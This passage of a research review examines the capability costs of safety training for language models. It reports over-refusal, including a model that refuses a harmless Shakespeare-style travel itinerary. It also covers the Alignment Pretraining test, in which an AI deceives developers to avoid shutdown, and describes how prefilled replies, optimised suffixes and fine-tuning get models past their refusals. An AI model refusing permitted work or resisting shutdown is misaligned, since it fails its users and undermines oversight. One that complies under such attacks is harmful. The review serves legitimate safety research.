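A model can avoid some of this loss by answering the safe part of a request. Training on refusals teaches it to sort requests into those it answers and those it refuses, so a harmless request in the wrong group gets no help. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that focuses on the safety of the reply instead. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together can then get a warning about bleach and ammonia, without instructions for producing the gas. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 Thinking and refusal training for the earlier o3.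 For a better test of the method, OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training, because GPT-5 Thinking and o3 differ in many other ways.

Kim and Kim tested reason-only replies, which work on a similar principle. When asked how to blow up a house, their model explained the danger and the law and pointed to professional help, without a stock apology. Reason-only replies raised the share of safe XSTest questions answered to 71%, from 39% with replies that also contained a refusal. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the reasons named the requested action, the model answered 80% of the safe questions and complied with 4 to 5% of the harmful requests.

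### Long and difficult tasks

A loss too small to notice in one step can ruin a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and a problem has n independent steps, it solves the problem with probability pⁿ. When safety training lowers p to p′, the share of its former success that remains is

$$\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose a model's chance of getting each step right falls from 0.99 to 0.98. Its success rate then falls by about 10% on ten-step problems and 64% on hundred-step ones. The real effect should be smaller if the model can notice and correct its mistakes.

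In some before-and-after comparisons, models lost a larger share of their score on harder problems. Huang and colleagues report in Safety Tax that s1.1-32B lost a quarter of its score on competition mathematics after training on SafeChain, but less than 5% on the easier MATH500. Niu and colleagues found that W-DOOR, one of the earlier methods they tested, reduced a model's score by 29% on school mathematics, 50% on MATH and 60% on olympiad problems.

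Accuracy could also fall first on harder problems because the model writes less reasoning, even if each step is as accurate as before. Zhu and colleagues showed this without a safety target by training their extra layer on short solutions and applying it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 42.9% on AIME24, but only from 87.8% to 86.4% on MATH500. At λ = 0.75, the model wrote about 700 tokens per AIME24 problem instead of 10,600, and accuracy fell to 11.3% on AIME24 and 70.9% on MATH500.

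DirectRefusal's one-sentence chains of thought may do damage in the same way. Researchers could separate the two causes by recording how much a model writes. If performance on hard problems drops while the chains of thought stay as long as before, accumulated errors are the more likely cause.

Length and difficulty can't fully explain which abilities degrade first, because over-refusal affects short, easy questions. In robotics, the AEGIS filter lowered success on long tasks in one test and raised it in another.

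### Abilities missing from the later data

The clearest evidence for the third explanation comes from Wołczyk and colleagues, whose robot lost the ability to do the last stage of a task while it practised the first two. In language models, Zhu and colleagues give the example of multi-turn conversation. Their preference data contained only single exchanges, but they tested the models on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. As λ rose from 0 to 2, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the opening question rose from 7.43 to 8.51, while its score on the follow-up rose briefly and then fell from 7.53 to 5.58.

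In one example, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars and was then asked to list the car colours from last to first. It ignored the puzzle and ranked colours by popularity. When the request began with "According to the above passage", it gave the right order. So the model could still use the earlier text, but no longer did so unless the request referred to it.

More training on conversations beforehand reduced the loss. After a second round of training on multi-turn dialogues, the follow-up score started at 7.20 and ended at 7.06.

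Other results in the same study count against this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters on the same single exchanges, its follow-up score rose from 7.01 to 7.80. Three other models with the extra layer also scored higher on follow-ups at every strength than they had at the start. Leaving an ability out of the training data therefore puts it at risk, but whether it degrades depends on what else the training changes.

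This explanation also overlaps with the one about the boundary. Over-refusal grows when the safety data lacks harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and adding them is the most direct remedy. Questions near the boundary are at particular risk because safety training changes how the model responds to them, even though the training data often omits them.

### Variety and calibration

Two other losses don't show up in accuracy. A model's replies may become less varied, or its confidence may stop matching its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, for example, it is right about 80% of the time.

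The best-known results date from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on part of MMLU, with an average gap of about 0.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. After further training, the gap was 7.4 points. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF made output much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, although it helped models handle unfamiliar inputs. In both cases the training covered much more than safety, and neither result shows whether the losses in calibration and variety came before or after losses in accuracy.

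Kim and Kim provide newer evidence on variety, though only for the first token of a reply. They measured its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. A model with four equally likely openings has an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one opening takes 97% of the probability and the other three take 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Training on replies that began with a refusal gave lower entropy than training on reasons alone, for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. A narrow choice of openings is harmless when the model should refuse anyway, but for the look-alikes it goes along with over-refusal. When Kim and Kim replaced the fixed refusal with 15 differently worded ones, the model answered 55% of safe XSTest questions instead of 39%.

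### A test for the order of loss

An experiment designed to find what goes first could combine the better parts of these studies:

1. Choose tests at the boundary, far from it and at high difficulty. For a language model, these could be pairs of harmful and harmless requests, a general knowledge test, and mathematics at several levels.
2. Train a control on the same amount of ordinary data without the safety examples. *FalseReject* (2025) compares its models with controls trained only on ordinary data, and tests both over-refusal and general ability.
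3. Run every test on the original model and at four or more strengths of the constraint, such as successive checkpoints or increasing numbers of safety examples.
4. Plot the relative loss on each test against the safety achieved, along with the same curve for the control.

Relative loss puts tests with different starting scores on one scale. If A(s) is the score at strength s and c is the score that guessing would give, then

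$$L(s)=\frac{A(0)-A(s)}{A(0)-c}$$

By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 2 loses 20% on GSM8K, where guessing scores about zero, and 4.5% on MMLU, where guessing among four answers scores 25%. If "first" means the first ability to lose 5%, mathematics degrades first, since it had already lost that much at λ = 0.5, while general knowledge still had not at λ = 2.

The tests should measure more than final success. A robot whose actions are filtered may slow down before it starts to fail, and a driving planner's collision score can fall while its progress score rises. The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought is worth recording for the same reason.

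Each test also needs enough questions, or the order of loss will reflect the size of the tests. After SafeChain training, the AIME24 score of s1.1-32B fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three questions out of 30. The 95% Wilson interval is 25 to 58% before training and 17 to 48% after, so the drop could easily be chance. Detecting a real fall of that size four times out of five would take about 350 questions for each version of the model if the two versions answered separate sets, and fewer if they answered the same questions. Zhu and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each problem, which removes some of the luck in a single attempt, but the result still depends on the same 30 problems.

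## When to add safety in the training of a general model

Most of the safety training described so far began after pretraining. A developer who controls pretraining can act much earlier, by removing or rewriting harmful text in the data. The developer can also add safety examples partway through, often in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining in which the model still learns to predict text but from a smaller and better selection. Developers usually leave the data alone and train for safety only at the end.

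The options for when to add safety differ most in how well that safety survives later fine-tuning. Customers often fine-tune a model on their own data, and *Unforgotten Safety* found that even harmless data can weaken the model's refusals.

### Filtering and rewriting the data from the start

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text. Classifiers scored how harmful each document was, from 0 to 5. Another language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason. The researchers then turned these dialogues into educational articles,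 which they call moral education.

Every model then received nearly the same instruction tuning, including safety examples, and all seemed about equally safe. Differences appeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded at that point.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text, with safety training only at the end | 38.8% |
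| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags and a safety-guided search | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than training on ordinary web text did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

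The last row also includes a run-time method. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search called SafeBeam compares several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The changes to the text account for 18.8 of the 30.4 points of improvement, and the tags and search account for the rest.

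When the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. That model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which makes the result weaker evidence for tagging early than it appears.

General ability was about the same as with ordinary web text, and over-refusal did not rise on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. However, *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the released model, SafeLM, followed precise instructions correctly only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for a standard model of the same size. It refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. But the two models had different instruction tuning, so the pretraining data may not be the cause.

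### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the same researchers varied when they introduced safety data (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, each model trained only on text that had passed the safety filter. A fourth model trained only on filtered text throughout. No model trained on unfiltered text first, so the experiment tests only when to add rewritten text, refusals and tags.

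The best starting point depended on the decoding method. Ordinary sampling draws each token at random from the most likely candidates, while SafeBeam steers away from the warning tag.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
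| Against optimised attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

In the optimised attacks, a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Adding safety from the start of training was the best preparation for SafeBeam on ordinary harmful requests, but not against these attacks.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model should learn general language and facts before it learns about safety, because safety lessons can then build on stable concepts. But SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and a model has longer to learn that link if the tags are present from the start. Supporting this, a simple classifier that read the model's internal signals could separate safe from harmful text more easily when safety training started earlier, especially with tags.

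The experiment doesn't fully separate the timing of safety data from its quantity. A model that starts on the safety mixture at 0% of training uses it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% uses it for only 240 billion. The researchers reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out the explanation that more is always better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when it is added. Giving each model the same amount of safety data and varying only when it appears in training would test this.

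Adding safety early did not reduce general ability. The table shows the average score on seven tests and the individual scores on the two with the clearest trends. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Start of safety data | Average | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never (filtered text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

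The model that saw only filtered text correctly answered less than half as many TriviaQA questions as the model that saw rewritten text from the start. Filtering out a document also removes its harmless facts, which rewriting can keep. The researchers also credit the quality of the synthetic text. However, these small models are too weak for some tests to reveal a loss. On CommonsenseQA, they scored between 19.7% and 22.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers.

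Over-refusal changed little. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied with slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, an earlier start led to slightly more refusals but better answers when the model complied.

### Adding good examples near the end of pretraining

Safety data can also change how a model predicts AI systems will behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one misaligned, such as deceiving developers to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated millions of documents about AI systems in such situations, including news articles, stories and textbook chapters. The AI chose the good action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in another.

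The documents made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action. The researchers wrote no matching documents for the second column.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
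| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked much better than filtering, and their effect extended to situations they didn't cover and lasted through the usual later training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted through further harmless training.

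After all later training, a model that had seen the good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw them only in the final 1% of pretraining. The second model used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Starting late is therefore attractive in practice. One pretraining run at this scale took about 20,000 processor-hours, whereas a developer can repeat the last 1% with far less compute until the examples work.

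The effect on general ability was small on average but uneven. These are scores for the finished models, and the average covers seven tests.

| Good examples added | Average | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 53% | 85% | 66% | 35% |
| Throughout | 45% | 51% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| Midtraining only | 47% | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
| Final 1% only | 47% | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% |

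Tice and colleagues describe this as a minimal safety tax. PIQA tests physical common sense with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The model that saw the examples throughout fell from 66% to 55%, losing more than two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by six points in both models that started seeing the examples late. The examples were added to the ordinary text and didn't replace any of it. But the researchers could do only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

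The test is also simple, since the model only chooses the better of two described actions. This is much easier than behaving well over a long task, which the researchers couldn't test because these models were too small. The constraint also differs from a rule against harmful answers because it concerns what the AI does on its own initiative.

Other developers are trying to add safety near the end of pretraining or from its start. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) mixes safety with general reasoning in midtraining and has the model generate its own training texts, much as Xie and colleagues had a model rewrite its safety examples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues for starting at the first token and compares the effects of timing to critical periods in visual development.

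### Whether safe data is enough

A model may be able to work out harmful answers from harmless data. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of drugs and their effects. The model is allowed to say what a drug does, including its dangerous side effects, because patients need to know. It is also allowed to name a drug that produces a wanted effect, such as lower blood pressure, but not one that produces a harmful effect, such as heart failure.

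Suppose the training text states that drug B causes heart failure, but contains no example of answering "Which drug causes heart failure?" The model has still learned from harmless examples how to name a drug from its effect. Applying that skill to the fact about drug B gives the forbidden answer.

The researchers pretrained small models on different versions of this world's text and then taught them to refuse. In one attack, they wrote the first word of the model's reply and let the model continue. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on harmless questions that also required working back from an effect to a drug. The table shows how often the model then gave a forbidden answer.

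| Pretraining data | Reply started by the attacker | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every mention of a harmful effect removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Forbidden answers removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a harmful effect from the training data made the model safe, but its accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of this loss follows from the design, since some permitted questions are about dangerous side effects, which the training data no longer covered. It is still a loss of competence, because a patient who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together needs that answer.

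The last row shows the researchers' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, which kept accuracy at 75.0%. It works in four steps:

1. A program divides each training document into passages, for example of up to 100 words.
2. A small safety classifier judges each passage.
3. The program inserts the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, after the passage. After an unsafe verdict, it adds a marker that ends the text.
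4. Instruction tuning uses replies in the same format, so the finished model judges its own writing as it goes and stops after an unsafe passage.

The method also worked on real text. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and compared adding the reflections during pretraining, instruction tuning, both or neither. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under two kinds of attack.

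| Reflections added in | Reply started by the attacker | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Instruction tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Adding reflections only at the end achieved about four fifths of the full reduction in both attacks. Reflections in pretraining did not help on their own, because the model stopped producing them when instruction tuning used a different format. With the right tuning, they led to a further reduction with little loss of accuracy. The model averaged 46.8% on six general tests, compared with 47.6% for the standard model, and was slightly more helpful on harmless requests.

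Late training also held up better under harmless fine-tuning than it had for Maini and colleagues. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, models stayed safe whether they had learned to reflect throughout training or only at the end. The two groups differed after fine-tuning on harmful examples, which soon erased the habit of reflecting in models that had learned it only at the end.

For both models, though, the researchers mixed about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the new data and started each reply with the token that begins a reflection. Without these measures, the success rate of harmful requests against the model trained with reflections throughout rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. A company that runs its own model can enforce both measures, but if it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, anyone can fine-tune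 the model without them.

### Keeping some toxic text

Removing bad text may also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, which made up as much as 25% of the data.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If v₁ and v₂ are the directions of two concepts, each of length 1, then the overlap is

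$$|v_1\cdot v_2|$$

Suppose a developer moves the model's internal signals one unit away from toxicity. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, this also shifts that concept by 0.8 units. With an overlap of 0.2, the shift is only 0.2 units. In a toy model, a rare concept overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as the model saw more examples of it. In the larger models, classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal signals when the training data included 4chan.

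The models were then corrected with several methods, including steering, which shifts the internal signals while the model writes, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer some replies over others. Each cell shows a toxicity score from 0 to 100, then the error in predicting ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 2.62 |
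| Weak steering | 36.3 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 2.73 |

The models are best compared at a similar prediction error. With strong steering, the clean model had an error of 2.88 and a toxicity score of 19.8. With medium steering, the model trained with some toxic data had an error of 2.85 and a toxicity score of 8.2. It therefore lost less general ability for the same reduction in toxicity. The benefit was much smaller, less than two points, with supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind of safety training. Above 10% toxic data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

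These results agree with Maini and colleagues' finding that the safest text alone did not produce the safest model. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after all later training, their model with added documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model with ordinary text, though more often than the model with good examples.

But the result from insults should not be extended to dangerous knowledge. An example of an insult mostly teaches a model to recognise insults, which it must do to avoid them, while an example of a working cyberattack also teaches it how to carry one out. The uncorrected model was also more toxic, which matters if a developer publishes it without correcting it.

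### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese AI company Moonshot took material related to cyberattacks out of the training of a leading open-weight model before releasing it in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Refusal training would be a weak safeguard for such a model because users can fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall it after people have downloaded it.

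Moonshot ran the necessary control by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The loss was still small compared with the overall progress. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the new model's gain.

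Kimi K3.1 Pro may have kept so much skill for two reasons. It builds on K3 with much more training, so it probably retained whatever knowledge of attacks K3 had. It can also combine general programming skills with harmless knowledge of how software works, as the models in MedSafetyWorld combined harmless facts.

Moonshot intended this drop, so only a loss on harmless work would count as a safety tax. Defensive security is the harmless work most at risk. Software maintainers often have to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real and to check that a repair works. Attackers need the same skill, so a lower score on exploiting flaws probably means some loss for defenders too.

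The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. It therefore still programs well, but this doesn't show whether the cuts lowered its coding score. To measure any loss, Moonshot could test the versions with and without the cuts on general programming, finding and repairing flaws, and explaining known attacks to defenders.

Training a model to refuse affects defenders differently from removing its knowledge. A model that refuses too often still has the skill, so its developer can restore access for verified security staff, whereas a model that never learned the skill can't help anyone with it until someone retrains it.

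### Which lessons carry over from robots

The conflict between a constraint and its demonstrators has a close parallel in the training of a general model. Filtering text is like deleting the demonstrations in which a driver speeds, and it leaves the same gaps in the training data. Rewriting text is like relabelling demonstrations, and adding refusals and good examples is like adding new demonstrations of a safe technique. In both fields, showing the safe technique worked better than deletion alone. The audit also has a parallel, since Maini and colleagues scored their documents before training.

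The other close parallel is with the unfamiliar situations that follow a correction. When an attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply, the model is like Geiger and Straehle's car after the filter has forced it onto the side strip. The model has learned to refuse at the start of a reply but has little practice at stopping in the middle. Safety reflections provide that practice throughout training. Frequent checks also helped in both cases. Jung and colleagues' robots did better when the filter checked shorter segments. In a smaller version of the reflection experiment, models complied with 21% of harmful requests when passages had at most 100 words and 39% when they had up to 300.

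The parallel doesn't extend to the mathematics, because the linear and quadratic bounds on the error of a filtered policy assume a demonstrator who always acts safely, and people who write web text don't always do so.

Exact safety checks don't carry over to language models. A program can calculate whether an arm overlaps a glass, but a language model's developer has to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes. In tests by Li, Tang and colleagues, the classifier that wrote the reflections recognised 91% of unsafe replies and 96% of safe ones. For requests, it recognised 98% of unsafe ones but only 63% of safe ones. If 1% of the passages in a large corpus were unsafe, even the better error rates, those for replies, would lead the classifier to flag between 4% and 5% of all passages, and only about a fifth of those would be unsafe. That share may be higher in practice, because the test sets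 are probably harder than ordinary web text, but a model trained on such labels can still learn to avoid harmless subjects.

Robot safety filters also rely on known dynamics, which aren't enough for text. A robot's filter can calculate where the arm will be in a second and whether it can still stop. The next state of a text is easy to predict, but the harm depends on what a reader does with the text, and no program can calculate that.

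A language model can stop more easily than a robot because it can end its reply at any token. Jung and colleagues' robot needed a planner to find a way to brake without hitting anything. But ending the reply protects people only if the program holds back the text until the safety check is complete.

Retraining a robot's policy also leaves its filter in place, whereas further training can weaken a language model's refusals and reflections. A company that serves a model from its own computers can run every reply through a separate filter, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave that filter out.
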